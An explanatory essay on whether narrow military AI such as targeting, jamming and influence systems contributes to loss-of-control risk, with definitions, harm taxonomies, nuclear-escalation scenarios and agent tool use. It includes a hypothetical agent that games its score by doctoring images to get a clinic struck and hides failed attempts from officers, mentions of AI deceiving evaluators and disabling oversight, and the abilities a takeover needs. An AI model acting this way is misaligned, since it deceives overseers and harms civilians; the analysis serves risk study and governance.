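# Narrow Military AI and Loss of Control: Whether Targeting, Jamming and Influence Systems Bear on Misaligned-AI Catastrophe

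## What narrow military AI is and what counts as loss of control

Narrow military AI is software that armed forces use for one job, such as finding vehicles in drone video, disrupting enemy radios, or writing and placing messages to change what people believe. Such a system can do its job far better than any soldier and be useless at everything else. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm, worry mostly about an AI that can take up almost any task, works for long stretches without supervision, and pursues an objective its makers never intended. They call it a loss of control if people cannot stop such a system.

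People disagree about whether narrow military systems contribute to the risk of loss of control. Some think these systems raise only the risks of accidents, deliberate abuse and unplanned escalation in war. Others think they also matter for loss of control once a general AI can operate them. Still others think software with no general abilities can itself escape human control. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about vocabulary. According to *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, some people use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, others to mean defence against human attackers, and others to mean keeping control of a misaligned AI.

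### What the systems do

A targeting system takes in images and signals, such as drone video, satellite pictures, radar returns and intercepted calls. It produces detections, each with a map position, a label such as "tank" or "launcher", and usually a confidence score. More elaborate versions combine several sources and rank the detections by urgency for an officer. People decide whether the label is right, whether the law and their orders allow an attack, and whether to fire. How much of this they really decide depends on how long they have for each item and whether they can see the evidence behind the label.

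Jamming, a branch of electronic warfare, disrupts an opponent's radio, radar or navigation signals, usually by transmitting noise or false signals on the same frequencies. An AI jammer receives radio signals through an antenna, identifies which transmitters are active, chooses a frequency, power level and signal shape, and adjusts these when the opponent changes its own signals. An opponent's radar may change its signals many times a second, too fast for a person to approve each adjustment. So people decide beforehand where and when the jammer may transmit and which frequencies it must avoid, such as their own and those of civil aviation.

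An influence system takes in data about an audience, such as posts, networks of followers, and records of which earlier messages people clicked or shared. It produces text, pictures or video and chooses who sees which version and when. Human operators choose the audience and the campaign's aim, and may or may not read the messages before they go out.

The word "narrow" fits influence systems least well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) reserves it for models or systems designed for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results, and contrasts these with general-purpose AI, which can do many different things. An influence system is designed for one job, but the part that writes its text may well be a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing that can also produce computer code or summarise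 a contract. For questions of risk, it is safer to define a narrow system by its abilities than by its design, as one that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks and cannot take up unrelated ones. An influence system meets that definition only as long as the software around the language model restricts it to its one job.

### Competence, generality and autonomy

An AI system's competence is how well it does a task, its generality is how many unrelated tasks it can do, and its autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding. A system can have any one of these without the others, but discussions of "powerful" AI tend to conflate them.

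Competence, autonomy and generality are separate properties, so calling a weapon autonomous does not indicate how general it is. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else. A land mine is about as autonomous as a weapon can be, since nobody decides when it goes off, but it cannot tell a soldier from an animal. A chatbot that only answers questions is very general but has very little autonomy. Some warships carry guns that, once the crew has switched them on, detect incoming missiles and fire by themselves. These guns are both competent and autonomous, but only at that one job.

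Autonomy also differs from the other two in that the people who deploy a system largely choose it. The same targeting software can send its list to an officer or steer a gun directly, with no change to how it detects targets. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research split this choice into affordances and permissions. An affordance is something a deployed system is able to do in its setting, such as reading data, sending orders or spending money. A permission is what its operators have authorised it to do. A jammer whose transmitter reaches civil aviation frequencies has the affordance to jam them, even if standing orders withhold the permission. Those orders work only if the software follows them, whereas engineers can remove the affordance by limiting the transmitter itself. Stix and colleagues advise asking first whether a system needs an affordance at all, then cutting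 permissions to the least the task requires.

A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and across many domains, choosing its own intermediate actions. Most general agents also have tool access, the ability to call other software or machines and receive their results. A narrow system can be one of those tools. For example, an agent could request a list of coordinates from targeting software. The software remains narrow, but the two together can do much more than either alone.

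An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives its developers and operators did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the goal the developers state is a poor stand-in for what they want. For example, researchers who used human feedback to improve a model's answers found that it got better at convincing the people who judged it but no better at being correct. In the second, the system learns the wrong lesson from good data. One team trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When the team moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

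That game-playing agent was very narrow, so misalignment does not require generality. But the agent had no means of resisting when the researchers noticed its misalignment.

### Loss of control and its degrees

In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues say loss of control occurs when at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether a disaster that people could reverse at enormous cost would count. The 2026 definition includes such disasters.

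The definition covers only general-purpose systems. Read literally, it excludes any loss of control caused by a target detector, unless a general-purpose system is using the detector. But the definition is limited in this way because the report it comes from is about general-purpose AI, and that report contains no argument that narrow systems are safe in this respect. A definition that leaves the question open would describe loss of control as AI systems acting in ways that the people responsible cannot reliably predict, constrain or override, to degrees that range up to the irreversible.

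This is close to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording is broad enough to cover small events. Stix and colleagues mention a coding assistant that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That incident would fall under the European wording but far outside the international one.

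(Armed forces add a difficulty of their own, because they already use the phrase. In the US defence documents that Stix and colleagues reviewed, "loss of control" can refer to an enemy seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to stolen information, or to interference with command networks. An officer and an AI researcher could agree that a system runs a high risk of it and have different events in mind.)

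To put the meanings in order, Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation** is an event that does some harm or causes inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult to contain, though possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as anything can be, and the standard example is human extinction.

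They arrived at these by reading 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the damage. They planned to plot each of the 12 by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The literature contained little about persistence, however, so they used a single figure, the economic cost, for both, and the chart's two axes in effect measure the same thing.

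A threshold of about $1.4 billion separates Deviation, the lowest degree of loss of control, from the higher degrees. The figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none of them is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that none of the boundaries is exact, but the degrees are still useful for distinguishing a misbehaving program from human extinction.

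Loss of control of any degree can be active, where an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, or passive, where people come to rely on AI for important decisions until they no longer direct events. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter to the active kind, while the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both. An army that can no longer choose targets without its software has moved toward passive loss of control, even if the software has never misbehaved.

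Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar distinction because adversarial and accidental loss of control need different responses. In adversarial cases, an AI works against human control. Accidental cases include AI systems interacting faster than people can intervene. For accidental cases, he recommends pre-set automatic cut-offs, like trading halts in stock markets, because the process ends once something breaks the connection between the systems. An adversary adapts, so the response has to be a planned series of increasingly drastic measures.

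### Whose objective the harm served

Debates about military AI involve four classes of harm: accidents, misuse, escalation and loss of control. An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails at its task. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a working system. Escalation is the growth of a conflict in scope or violence beyond what the parties intended.

One question does most of the work of telling them apart: whose objective did the harmful outcome serve? In an accident it served nobody's. In misuse it served the objective of a person. In escalation, each step served the side that took it, while the outcome served neither side. In loss of control of the sort that worries safety researchers most, it served an objective of the AI system that its operators did not intend. (An "objective" in this sense implies nothing about feelings or awareness. It is whatever result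 the system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change.)

The closest published version of the question is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025). It sorts risks by what drives them. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated. Structural risks, which include escalation, come from incentives among many parties, with no single party at fault. Older schemes often had only accident and misuse, which leaves out structural risks, as *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) notes.

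The DeepMind categories need one adjustment for armies. In that scheme, misuse means harm against the developer's intent, but the developer of a targeting system intends harm from the start. A strike is wrongful when it hits someone protected by the law or by orders, and the question of whose objective was served applies to such strikes.

Suppose a missile hits a clinic and kills forty people. The clinic was on that morning's strike list because targeting software had labelled it a command post.

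Suppose the software learned what command posts look like from pictures of another region. It is an accident if the software then mislabels the clinic as a command post because of the cluster of antennas on its roof, and an officer with half a minute for each item approves the label.

Or suppose the software works well, and a commander wants the clinic destroyed because its doctors treat insurgents. He lowers the confidence threshold until the building appears on the target list, then approves the strike with the list as his excuse. This is misuse, because the deaths served his objective.

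The strike could also be a product of escalation. Each side may have kept widening the categories of target its software is allowed to nominate, in response to the other's latest strikes, until "command post" includes any building with a military relay on the roof. Each change would have made sense to the side that ordered it, though neither wanted a war in which both bomb clinics.

Finally, suppose that a general agent runs the daily strike plan and calls the targeting software as one of its tools. The commanders want the enemy's command network broken, but the agent pursues a high count of destroyed command posts, because that count set its score in training. Real command posts have become scarce, so the agent crops and sharpens pictures of the clinic and resubmits them until the software labels it a command post. It leaves the failed attempts out of the summary that the officer reads.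 The resulting strike serves only the agent's objective.

If the officers find out that evening and cut the agent off, the episode is a Deviation on the scale above, even though forty people died. If they cannot remove the agent without losing their air defences during a war, it starts to look like the bounded degree.

The four strikes leave the same damage, and in each one the targeting software put a building on a list. Only records of who changed what, and why, would distinguish them. Real cases can also be mixed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) allows for misuse that opens the way to misalignment, as when a commander disables a check for his own purposes and an AI agent later takes advantage of its absence.

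Loss of control depends on whether anyone could have stopped the harm, as well as on who or what drove it. Gruetzemacher's fast-interacting systems serve nobody's objective, which makes the harm look like an accident or an escalation, yet the people responsible cannot override them. Stix and colleagues likewise argue that a plain malfunction could set off a loss of control even if researchers had solved misalignment. People who think that systems without general agency can escape control are asking whether anyone could stop the system, while people who think the risks are separate are usually asking who or what drove the harm.

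### Three senses of "bears on"

A narrow military system might cause loss of control. For example, two armies' automatic jammers, each adapting to the other, might black out civil navigation across a region faster than either side's operators could follow. This would not count as loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because neither jammer is a general-purpose system, but it would count under the broader wording, at least until someone cut the power.

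A narrow military system can also worsen a loss of control that something else caused. A misaligned agent that can reach a targeting network does more damage than one that can only write text. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that affect how bad the outcome is: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it is authorised to do. Military systems are highly critical almost by definition.

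In the third sense, narrow systems make a loss of control more likely without taking part in it, by changing how armies use other AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe how war itself might do this. Time pressure favours hasty deployment of AI over safe deployment. Understaffed institutions give AI systems roles in intelligence and decision-making, along with the access that comes with those roles. And when many human and artificial actors interact in a war, it becomes harder to notice or stop one that has gone wrong. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses, decline to quantify it, and allow that the effect could reverse where AI supports human judgement and people keep the power to intervene. Their subject is wars outside the great powers, and the argument applies to narrow systems only if a lead in targeting or jamming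 adds to the same pressures. Narrow systems could also reduce the risk, since an army with good targeting software has less reason to hand the job to a general agent.

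## The case that narrow military AI raises only accident, escalation and misuse risks

People who think the risks are separate accept that targeting software can be dangerous, but they claim that any harm it does comes from accidents, misuse or escalation. If they are right, research on misaligned AI has little to offer the people who build and regulate such software. Their argument starts from what a misaligned AI would have to do to take control from humanity.

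### What a takeover would require

Governments and companies would resist an AI that tried to take control, and they can cut its power, revoke its passwords or destroy the computers it runs on. To succeed anyway, the AI would need at least three abilities:

- It would have to plan across domains, because getting money, hiding, breaking into computers and persuading people to help are different problems, and a takeover would have to combine them.
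- It would have to keep pursuing its goal when people got in the way, and find another route when they closed one.
- It would have to take its overseers into account, including what they can see, what would alarm them and what they can switch off. Otherwise it would give itself away at the first clumsy attempt, while stopping it was still easy.

A target classifier has none of these abilities. It has learned about vehicles and buildings but nothing about the engineers who maintain it, so it cannot detect that they are about to shut it down. Even if it could, it outputs only a label with a confidence score, which would not hinder them.

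A jammer comes a little closer, because it changes its behaviour when an opponent resists. But the only resistance it can detect is the opponent's signals, and it can respond only with another signal. The crew can stop it by turning off the transmitter, whatever frequency it is using.

So when such a system does something terrible, either it has failed at its task or people chose the outcome, separately or in competition with each other. Narrow systems can still be misaligned. The game-playing agent that went to the coin's old position had learned the wrong goal, and a classifier can do something similar. If every training picture of a missile launcher shows snow on the ground, the classifier may learn to detect snow. A careful defender accepts this, but replies that a wrong goal in a system that cannot resist correction is a defect like any other, which engineers can find and correct by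 retraining the system.

The argument is weakest for influence systems. An influence system works by predicting how people will react, and that ability could extend to the people who oversee it. If a large language model writes its messages, the model may well be able to plan and to reason about who is watching. Defenders of the argument should therefore exclude systems that are narrow only in their assigned use.

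One can also dispute the starting point, because a takeover is only one form of loss of control. Two armies' jammers reacting to each other at machine speed might be another, even though they plan nothing. Those who hold the separate-risks position usually call this escalation. Their argument shows that a classifier cannot take over, but they would need a further argument to show that only a takeover counts as loss of control.

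### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute risks arise where a system is very high in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence, his word for competence. He suggests reading "AGI" as these three properties instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence". Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote in March 2025 that only humans had this combination of properties.

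Generality matters in this scheme because it makes a system's scope hard to predict. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, for example, learned to generate text and also acquired abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw. Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI whose results can be surprising but whose range of behaviour is as predictable as that of ordinary software. By this definition, a narrow jamming system may find a signal that surprises its designers, but it will not start doing unrelated tasks such as sending emails.

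Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems high in all three properties, making them responsible for harm even if they weren't careless. Courts already apply this standard to people who transport explosives. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that a system lacks one of the properties, or that its safety and controllability are sufficiently guaranteed. Self-driving cars, his example of a narrow but autonomous system, would stay under their existing regulation without the extra liability.

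Aguirre's scheme gives the separate-risks position only limited support. He writes that systems with two of the three properties carry "higher risk and will require major efforts to manage". A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, better than any soldier could, has two of them, because it is autonomous and highly competent. He compares a chainsaw, which is not safe but not inherently unsafe either, with a pet tiger. Applied to weapons, his scheme implies that an autonomous drone is a different kind of danger from AGI, but it leaves open how large that danger is.

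Two of his footnotes complicate the scheme further. In one, he says that an expert system for virology should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive, because the knowledge it contains is so dangerous. The same reasoning would apply to software that selects targets for nuclear missiles. In the other, he says that greatly increasing any one of the properties tends to increase the other two. Elsewhere in the essay, he notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough for public roads. Telling a surrendering soldier from one reaching for a weapon is probably the same sort of task. A targeting system good enough to be trusted with it might no longer be narrow.

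### How many people could autonomous weapons kill?

Even if the dangers of narrow systems differ in kind from those of misaligned AI, they could be just as large. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examines whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe by itself. It defines a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least a million people within minutes to several years, across several regions of the world. The million-death threshold was chosen as a middle value, since an earlier definition by Bostrom and Ćirković excluded disasters with 10,000 deaths, included those with 10 million, and left the range between them undecided.

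Maas and colleagues studied how many people could be killed by swarms, meaning large numbers of small armed drones that coordinate with each other, whereas most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns whether they are lawful and whether machines should decide to kill. They judged that swarms were unlikely to kill a million people in the near term, whether used by terrorists against the public or by states in war. A terrorist group would struggle to build up a large enough force unnoticed. For states, they cited cost, supply and alternatives.

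The cost estimate came from Aguirre, who had earlier campaigned against such weapons. He supposed that a killer drone could cost $100, that half of the drones would succeed, and that delivery would double the price. An attack causing 100,000 casualties would then cost about $40 million. Maas and colleagues cited a price of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads, and a single nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands. They concluded that swarms would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Swarms also have the advantage of not requiring uranium or plutonium.

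Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Scaled up, Aguirre's figures imply that causing a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million. That many drones is a thousand times the number of attack drones in the estimate, but only two-fifths of the five million consumer drones sold in 2020. Maas and colleagues allow that an attack on the catastrophic scale could become feasible if commercial factories switched to making weapons.

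Later events have weakened this part of their case the most. The estimate predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, in which both sides came to use small attack drones in huge numbers. Most of those drones had human pilots, so they were not the weapons Maas and colleagues had in mind, but the war showed that a motivated state can expand production very quickly. Maas and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that the US Navy was discussing defences against swarms of up to a million drones as early as 2020.

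The argument from alternatives is stronger. A state that wants to kill millions and has the industry to build millions of autonomous drones can probably build nuclear weapons too, or already has them. Maas and colleagues cite the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's judgement that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most other major nuclear weapons. They expect armies to add swarms to their existing deterrents without giving up any of them.

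They leave several cases open. Drones could carry chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the number of deaths would then depend mostly on the cargo. Drones could also attack nuclear power plants or narrow shipping canals, with effects far from the target. And a government could use them for mass repression or genocide. Here the definition has a limit, because it would not count a genocide of three million people within one country as a global catastrophe.

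Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) reached a similar view in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, where they looked for ways AI could affect the far future. They found it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe. They said this in a footnote without any calculation, so it is a second opinion rather than new evidence. In the same footnote, they said the spread of such weapons would still raise the risk of catastrophe. In the main text, they suggested that automated border patrols might fire on each other by accident, or that conflict-prediction software might wrongly warn of an imminent attack, and that a war could follow.

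The separate-risks position does not depend on either estimate. If a government killed two million people with a swarm, the deaths would serve that government's objective, so the event would be misuse, while a faulty order that sent the swarm to the wrong country would be an accident. Maas and colleagues estimated how large the harm could be, whereas the position is about its cause, so someone can accept that narrow weapons might kill millions and still deny that misaligned AI would be involved.

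### Six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely

Maas and colleagues see a larger danger in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. The weapons already exist, so AI would only have to make their use more likely. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They also cite estimates that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas could put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, because smoke would cool the climate and ruin harvests. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind that figure, but a nuclear war could pass the threshold of a million deaths without any change in the climate.

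They describe six scenarios in which AI raises the chance of such a war. All six concern nuclear command and control, which includes the warning, communication and weapon systems and the people who order, carry out or prevent nuclear strikes.

1. A state gives AI a direct part in nuclear decisions, by letting it authorise a launch or choose targets after a launch order. Few states seemed interested in this in 2023, and American officials said they would always keep a person in the decision. There is a partial precedent, however. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which officers could switch on in a crisis. It would then launch the country's missiles almost automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. The danger in any such system is a false alarm.
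2. AI speeds up a conflict, and leaders have less time to decide. The AI need not even be in use, since a government may act rashly because it believes that its rival has a faster system.
3. Armed forces and companies put AI into systems near the nuclear forces, such as electrical grids, computers that deliver intelligence, or the vehicles that transport warheads. A failure there spreads to nuclear command.
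4. AI fills the news and intelligence channels with false or contradictory material, and leaders cannot work out what is happening. A third country could exploit the confusion to set two others against each other.
5. Hackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems. The victim may not know who did it. It may also misread an attack on ordinary military networks as an attack on its nuclear forces, if both use the same equipment.
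6. AI in other parts of the armed forces upsets the balance between nuclear powers. Cheap underwater drones might track the submarines that a country relies on to retaliate. Its rival might then be tempted to strike first, or the country might fear that it would.

Maas and colleagues sort the resulting wars by how they start. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly escalates, for example because AI has convinced it that a first strike would succeed. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes the war. In accidental escalation, weapons are used without a properly informed decision, through some mix of human and machine failure.

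The scenarios are hypothetical, and Maas and colleagues do not estimate how much any of them adds to the chance of war. They say this depends on how quickly a country's nuclear forces are set up to fire, how old and vulnerable to hacking its command systems are, how soon it adopts AI that is not ready, whether rivals talk to each other, and luck.

None of the six scenarios requires a misaligned AI. The first could be an accident, the hacking is misuse, and the struggle over submarines is escalation. The list is the best available evidence for the view that the risks are separate, because it describes how military AI could help to kill hundreds of millions of people through errors and human choices alone.

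But an AI agent could exploit some of the weak points in nuclear command that the list describes. In the examples, a state or a terrorist group provokes a war between two other parties, but a misaligned general agent with access to the networks could do the same. Some writers argue that existing weapons and command networks lower the ability a misaligned AI would need to cause a catastrophe, which they call arsenal overhang. Maas and colleagues left AGI out of their analysis because they were studying present and near-term systems. They added that its risks could be especially significant in a military setting, and called for "caution rather than complacency". Their chapter therefore supports the claim that narrow systems can cause catastrophes without misalignment, but it does not test whether such systems could add to a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

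### What the position implies for priorities

If this position is right, governments should treat narrow military AI much like other dangerous equipment. They should prioritise testing, human authorisation and communication between rivals in a crisis, and spend little of their effort on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives people intend.

Testing works better on narrow AI systems than on general ones. An engineer can show a classifier thousands of pictures, measure its error rate, and expect a similar rate on similar pictures in the field, because the classifier does not behave differently when someone is checking it. A general system may behave differently under evaluation. Aguirre notes that such systems have, in some circumstances, deceived their evaluators about their goals and tried to disable oversight. Alignment research has to deal with this problem,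 which classifiers do not pose.

Testing is difficult in war because the enemy changes. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that a system that does well in controlled tests may behave unpredictably when an opponent manipulates what it sees. The threat to the people who deployed the system then comes from the enemy, and armies have long experience of enemies. Maas and colleagues ask researchers to study this kind of weakness, and to work with the defence industry on clearer purchasing rules and on limits that nobody should cross.

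Human authorisation deals with the errors that testing misses, provided the person has enough time and information to disagree with the machine's recommendation. Garcia doubts that they will, arguing that AI shortens the time available for a decision and that commanders may rely on its recommendations instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. At worst, people would start an escalation, lose control of it and only be able to watch.

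That is loss of control under the broad definition, but a defender of the separate-risks position can accept the label without changing the recommendations. Giving either army's system better goals doesn't slow the two systems down. It helps to require that certain actions wait for a person, and to give that person enough time to think. This argument seems right for systems that react to each other without any plan. But it makes "only accident, escalation and misuse" a claim about causes and remedies, and people could still lose control in the ordinary sense.

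Crisis communication is meant for cases where fear causes the harm, such as a government rushing because it overestimates its rival's AI. Garcia lists confidence-building measures, steps that let rivals check or trust each other's behaviour, among the main gaps in the governance of military AI. Governments keep their military AI secret, so others assume the worst. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024, 165 states voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, with two against, but neither creates an enforceable rule. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017 without producing a binding agreement.

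Clarke and Whittlestone give a reason not to separate the two agendas completely. They think successfully governing autonomous weapons would be useful practice, and set a precedent, for governing advanced AI. If so, an agreement on drones could reduce the risk from misaligned AI even if drones themselves don't add to that risk.

### When armies join the systems together

The argument so far considers systems one at a time, but armies usually use several together. The officer who receives a list of targets may also receive a jamming plan, an intelligence summary and a forecast of the enemy's reaction, each from different software, and some of that software may use the others' output as input. Maas and colleagues refer to normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems. Adding an automated component, even as a safeguard, can make the whole system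 more dangerous because it becomes harder to understand and people trust the machine too much. Testing every part therefore does not show that the combination is safe. A defender of the narrow-risk case can still call the resulting failures accidents, but cannot infer from the parts that the combination lacks the three abilities a takeover would need. Planning across domains, for instance, might come from connecting systems that each work in only one domain.

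Aguirre responds that people can combine AI and ordinary software into a composite system that is highly general, highly capable and still strictly controllable. Some components may be black boxes, whose workings nobody understands in detail, but none can be close to AGI. The components must also work together in ways that people can monitor and understand, even if a less intelligible way of exchanging information would be more efficient.

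Aguirre sets two conditions for strict control. People must be deeply and centrally involved in what the system does and not delegate key decisions to it, and to the extent that the system acts autonomously, guarantees must limit the scope of its actions. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs are feasible today for fairly short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI tools will extend them to much more complex software, which he calls a very ambitious program.

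A composite system might find targets, plan the jamming that protects the aircraft, and recommend strikes. Engineers could probably prove, for example, that the small program that releases a weapon does nothing without a valid code from an authorised officer. That would limit what the system can do by itself, but it would not ensure that the officer sees accurate information. The target classifier's error rate would also be very hard to guarantee, because any rate measured before the war depends on the enemy behaving as it did in the test data. Aguirre does not claim that armies could meet his conditions now. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on alternatives to AGI, he writes that AI built into weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither.

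The condition about people matters most. Under Aguirre's scheme, the composite is already highly general and highly capable. Only its low autonomy keeps it out of the region he considers most dangerous, and its autonomy is low because people make the key decisions. If an army under attack let the composite act on its own recommendations for a night because the officers could not keep up, it would have all three properties without any change to its components, at least if its parts work together as well as Aguirre hopes.

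So the separate-risks position can cover joined systems, as long as human authorisation is a condition of the classification rather than a precaution added afterwards, and composites with a component close to AGI are excluded. Engineers who need to connect a dozen narrow programs may well find it easiest to let a general agent call each of them as a tool, and the more capable that agent is, the less Aguirre's answer applies.

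## The case that tool access makes narrow systems part of loss-of-control risk

The separate-risks argument loses its main support when a general agent calls narrow programs as tools. It assumed that the harmful system could not plan across domains, get around obstacles or take its overseers into account. A targeting program still cannot do these things, but the agent calling it may be able to. The claim is that a misaligned agent with a jammer can do things that neither could do alone, so a risk assessment has to cover the two together.

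### How an agent calls a tool

Most current general agents consist of a large language model and the software around it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, describes how such agents would work in war. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) The agent repeats a cycle of planning, acting and checking, roughly as follows:

1. Engineers give the model a written description of each tool, including what it does and which inputs it needs.
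2. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the model breaks it into smaller tasks.
3. When a task needs a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. A request to targeting software might contain a map square, a time window and the word "mortar".
4. A program around the model checks the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from.
5. The model compares the result with the goal, then writes another request, changes the plan or stops.

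The program in step 4 passes everything between the model and the tool, and the tool receives only the inputs in the request. Targeting software gets a map square but not the reason for the search, so it works equally well for an agent protecting a hospital and one planning to shell it.

Engineers used to write special code to connect an AI agent to each tool, but standard formats such as the Model Context Protocol now make it much easier to add a new one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the spread of these standards may matter as much for general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills.

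### What each part contributes

The agent contributes the goal and the plan. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent could go through all the video, notice that three cameras had caught a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and reply with a probability and its reasons. Older software could sort data only by goals engineers had set beforehand, such as an alert when something crosses a perimeter, so it could not take up a search for a hostage in the middle of an operation.

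Tools give a language model skills and means of acting that it lacks on its own. The model may be bad at spotting a camouflaged launcher in a blurred image, and it cannot jam anything without a transmitter.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the same division of labour with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the revenue figures, and another to analyse the trend by running code. The group can do financial analysis that no member could do alone. The example is not based on an experiment, and it concerns a future economy of many agents. The military case is simpler because a single agent does the planning and the tools need no goals of their own.

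*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) offers a way to assess such a combination. It defines a system's agency by how well the system can act towards a goal, model the outcomes of its actions, and adapt when those outcomes change. The definition applies to the whole system, which can score highly even if its parts are much simpler. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that a narrow domain and a lack of long-term planning make a model safer, but that a combined system may overcome both limitations.

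Giving an agent access to narrow military systems does not make it misaligned. Armies want to combine these systems with an aligned agent because it would carry out their plans faster. The composition argument therefore depends on the agent being misaligned and competent enough to plan. Each tool such an agent can use may increase the harm it does and make it harder to stop.

### A planning agent with three tools

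Suppose a brigade has to keep a bridge open for three days so that supplies can cross. The commander gives this order to a planning agent connected to three narrow systems. One finds mortars and vehicles in drone video, another jams radio and mobile-phone signals around the bridge, and the third writes text messages to people in nearby villages, mostly warnings to stay off the road. The brigade can give the agent one of three levels of permission for each system.

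| System | Permission to read | Permission to recommend | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | See detections, positions and confidence scores | Put a detection on an officer's strike list | Send coordinates straight to an armed drone |
| Jamming | See which transmitters are active, including friendly ones | Propose frequencies, power and times | Switch the transmitter on |
| Message-writing | See who opened and answered earlier messages | Draft messages for an officer to approve | Send messages |

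Permission to read is the safest kind, but the line between reading and acting is easy to blur. Davidovic points out that an agent with poor data can direct another sensor to the area without going back to the operator. A brigade might count this as reading, but if the sensor is a drone over a village, the enemy can see it and shoot at it.

How safe it is to let a system make recommendations depends on how well an officer can check them. For a recommended target, the officer can look at the picture. For a jamming plan, he can compare the frequencies with a list of forbidden ones, but he may not know who else depends on the other frequencies. If an influence system drafts ten thousand versions of a message, he can read only a few of them carefully.

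A system's permission to act matters most when nobody can undo the action. A crew can stop jamming by cutting the power, though the consequences may continue. A false message can be corrected only after some people have acted on it, and a strike cannot be undone.

According to the US Department of War's press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Agent Network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is the department's own account of a system it was launching. It describes what the system is permitted to do and does not establish how well commanders can check the options.

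**The agent is aligned but mistaken.** The targeting software reports a possible mortar in a farmyard with 60% confidence, and the agent records it as a mortar position. The agent proposes jamming the mobile network around the farm because enemy drones sometimes use it, and an officer agrees. The jamming blocks the agent's warning to the family at the farm. The agent sees no phone activity there, concludes that the family has left, and puts the farm on the strike list as a mortar position with no civilians nearby. The officer approves the strike.

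This is an accident, because the agent was pursuing the goal its commander gave it. If the jamming had also crossed a border, and the neighbouring state had mistaken it for the start of an attack and fired back, the result would have been escalation. With read-only permission, the agent could still have written a misleading report, but it could not have created the false evidence by jamming. With permission to act, it would have struck without any officer looking at the picture.

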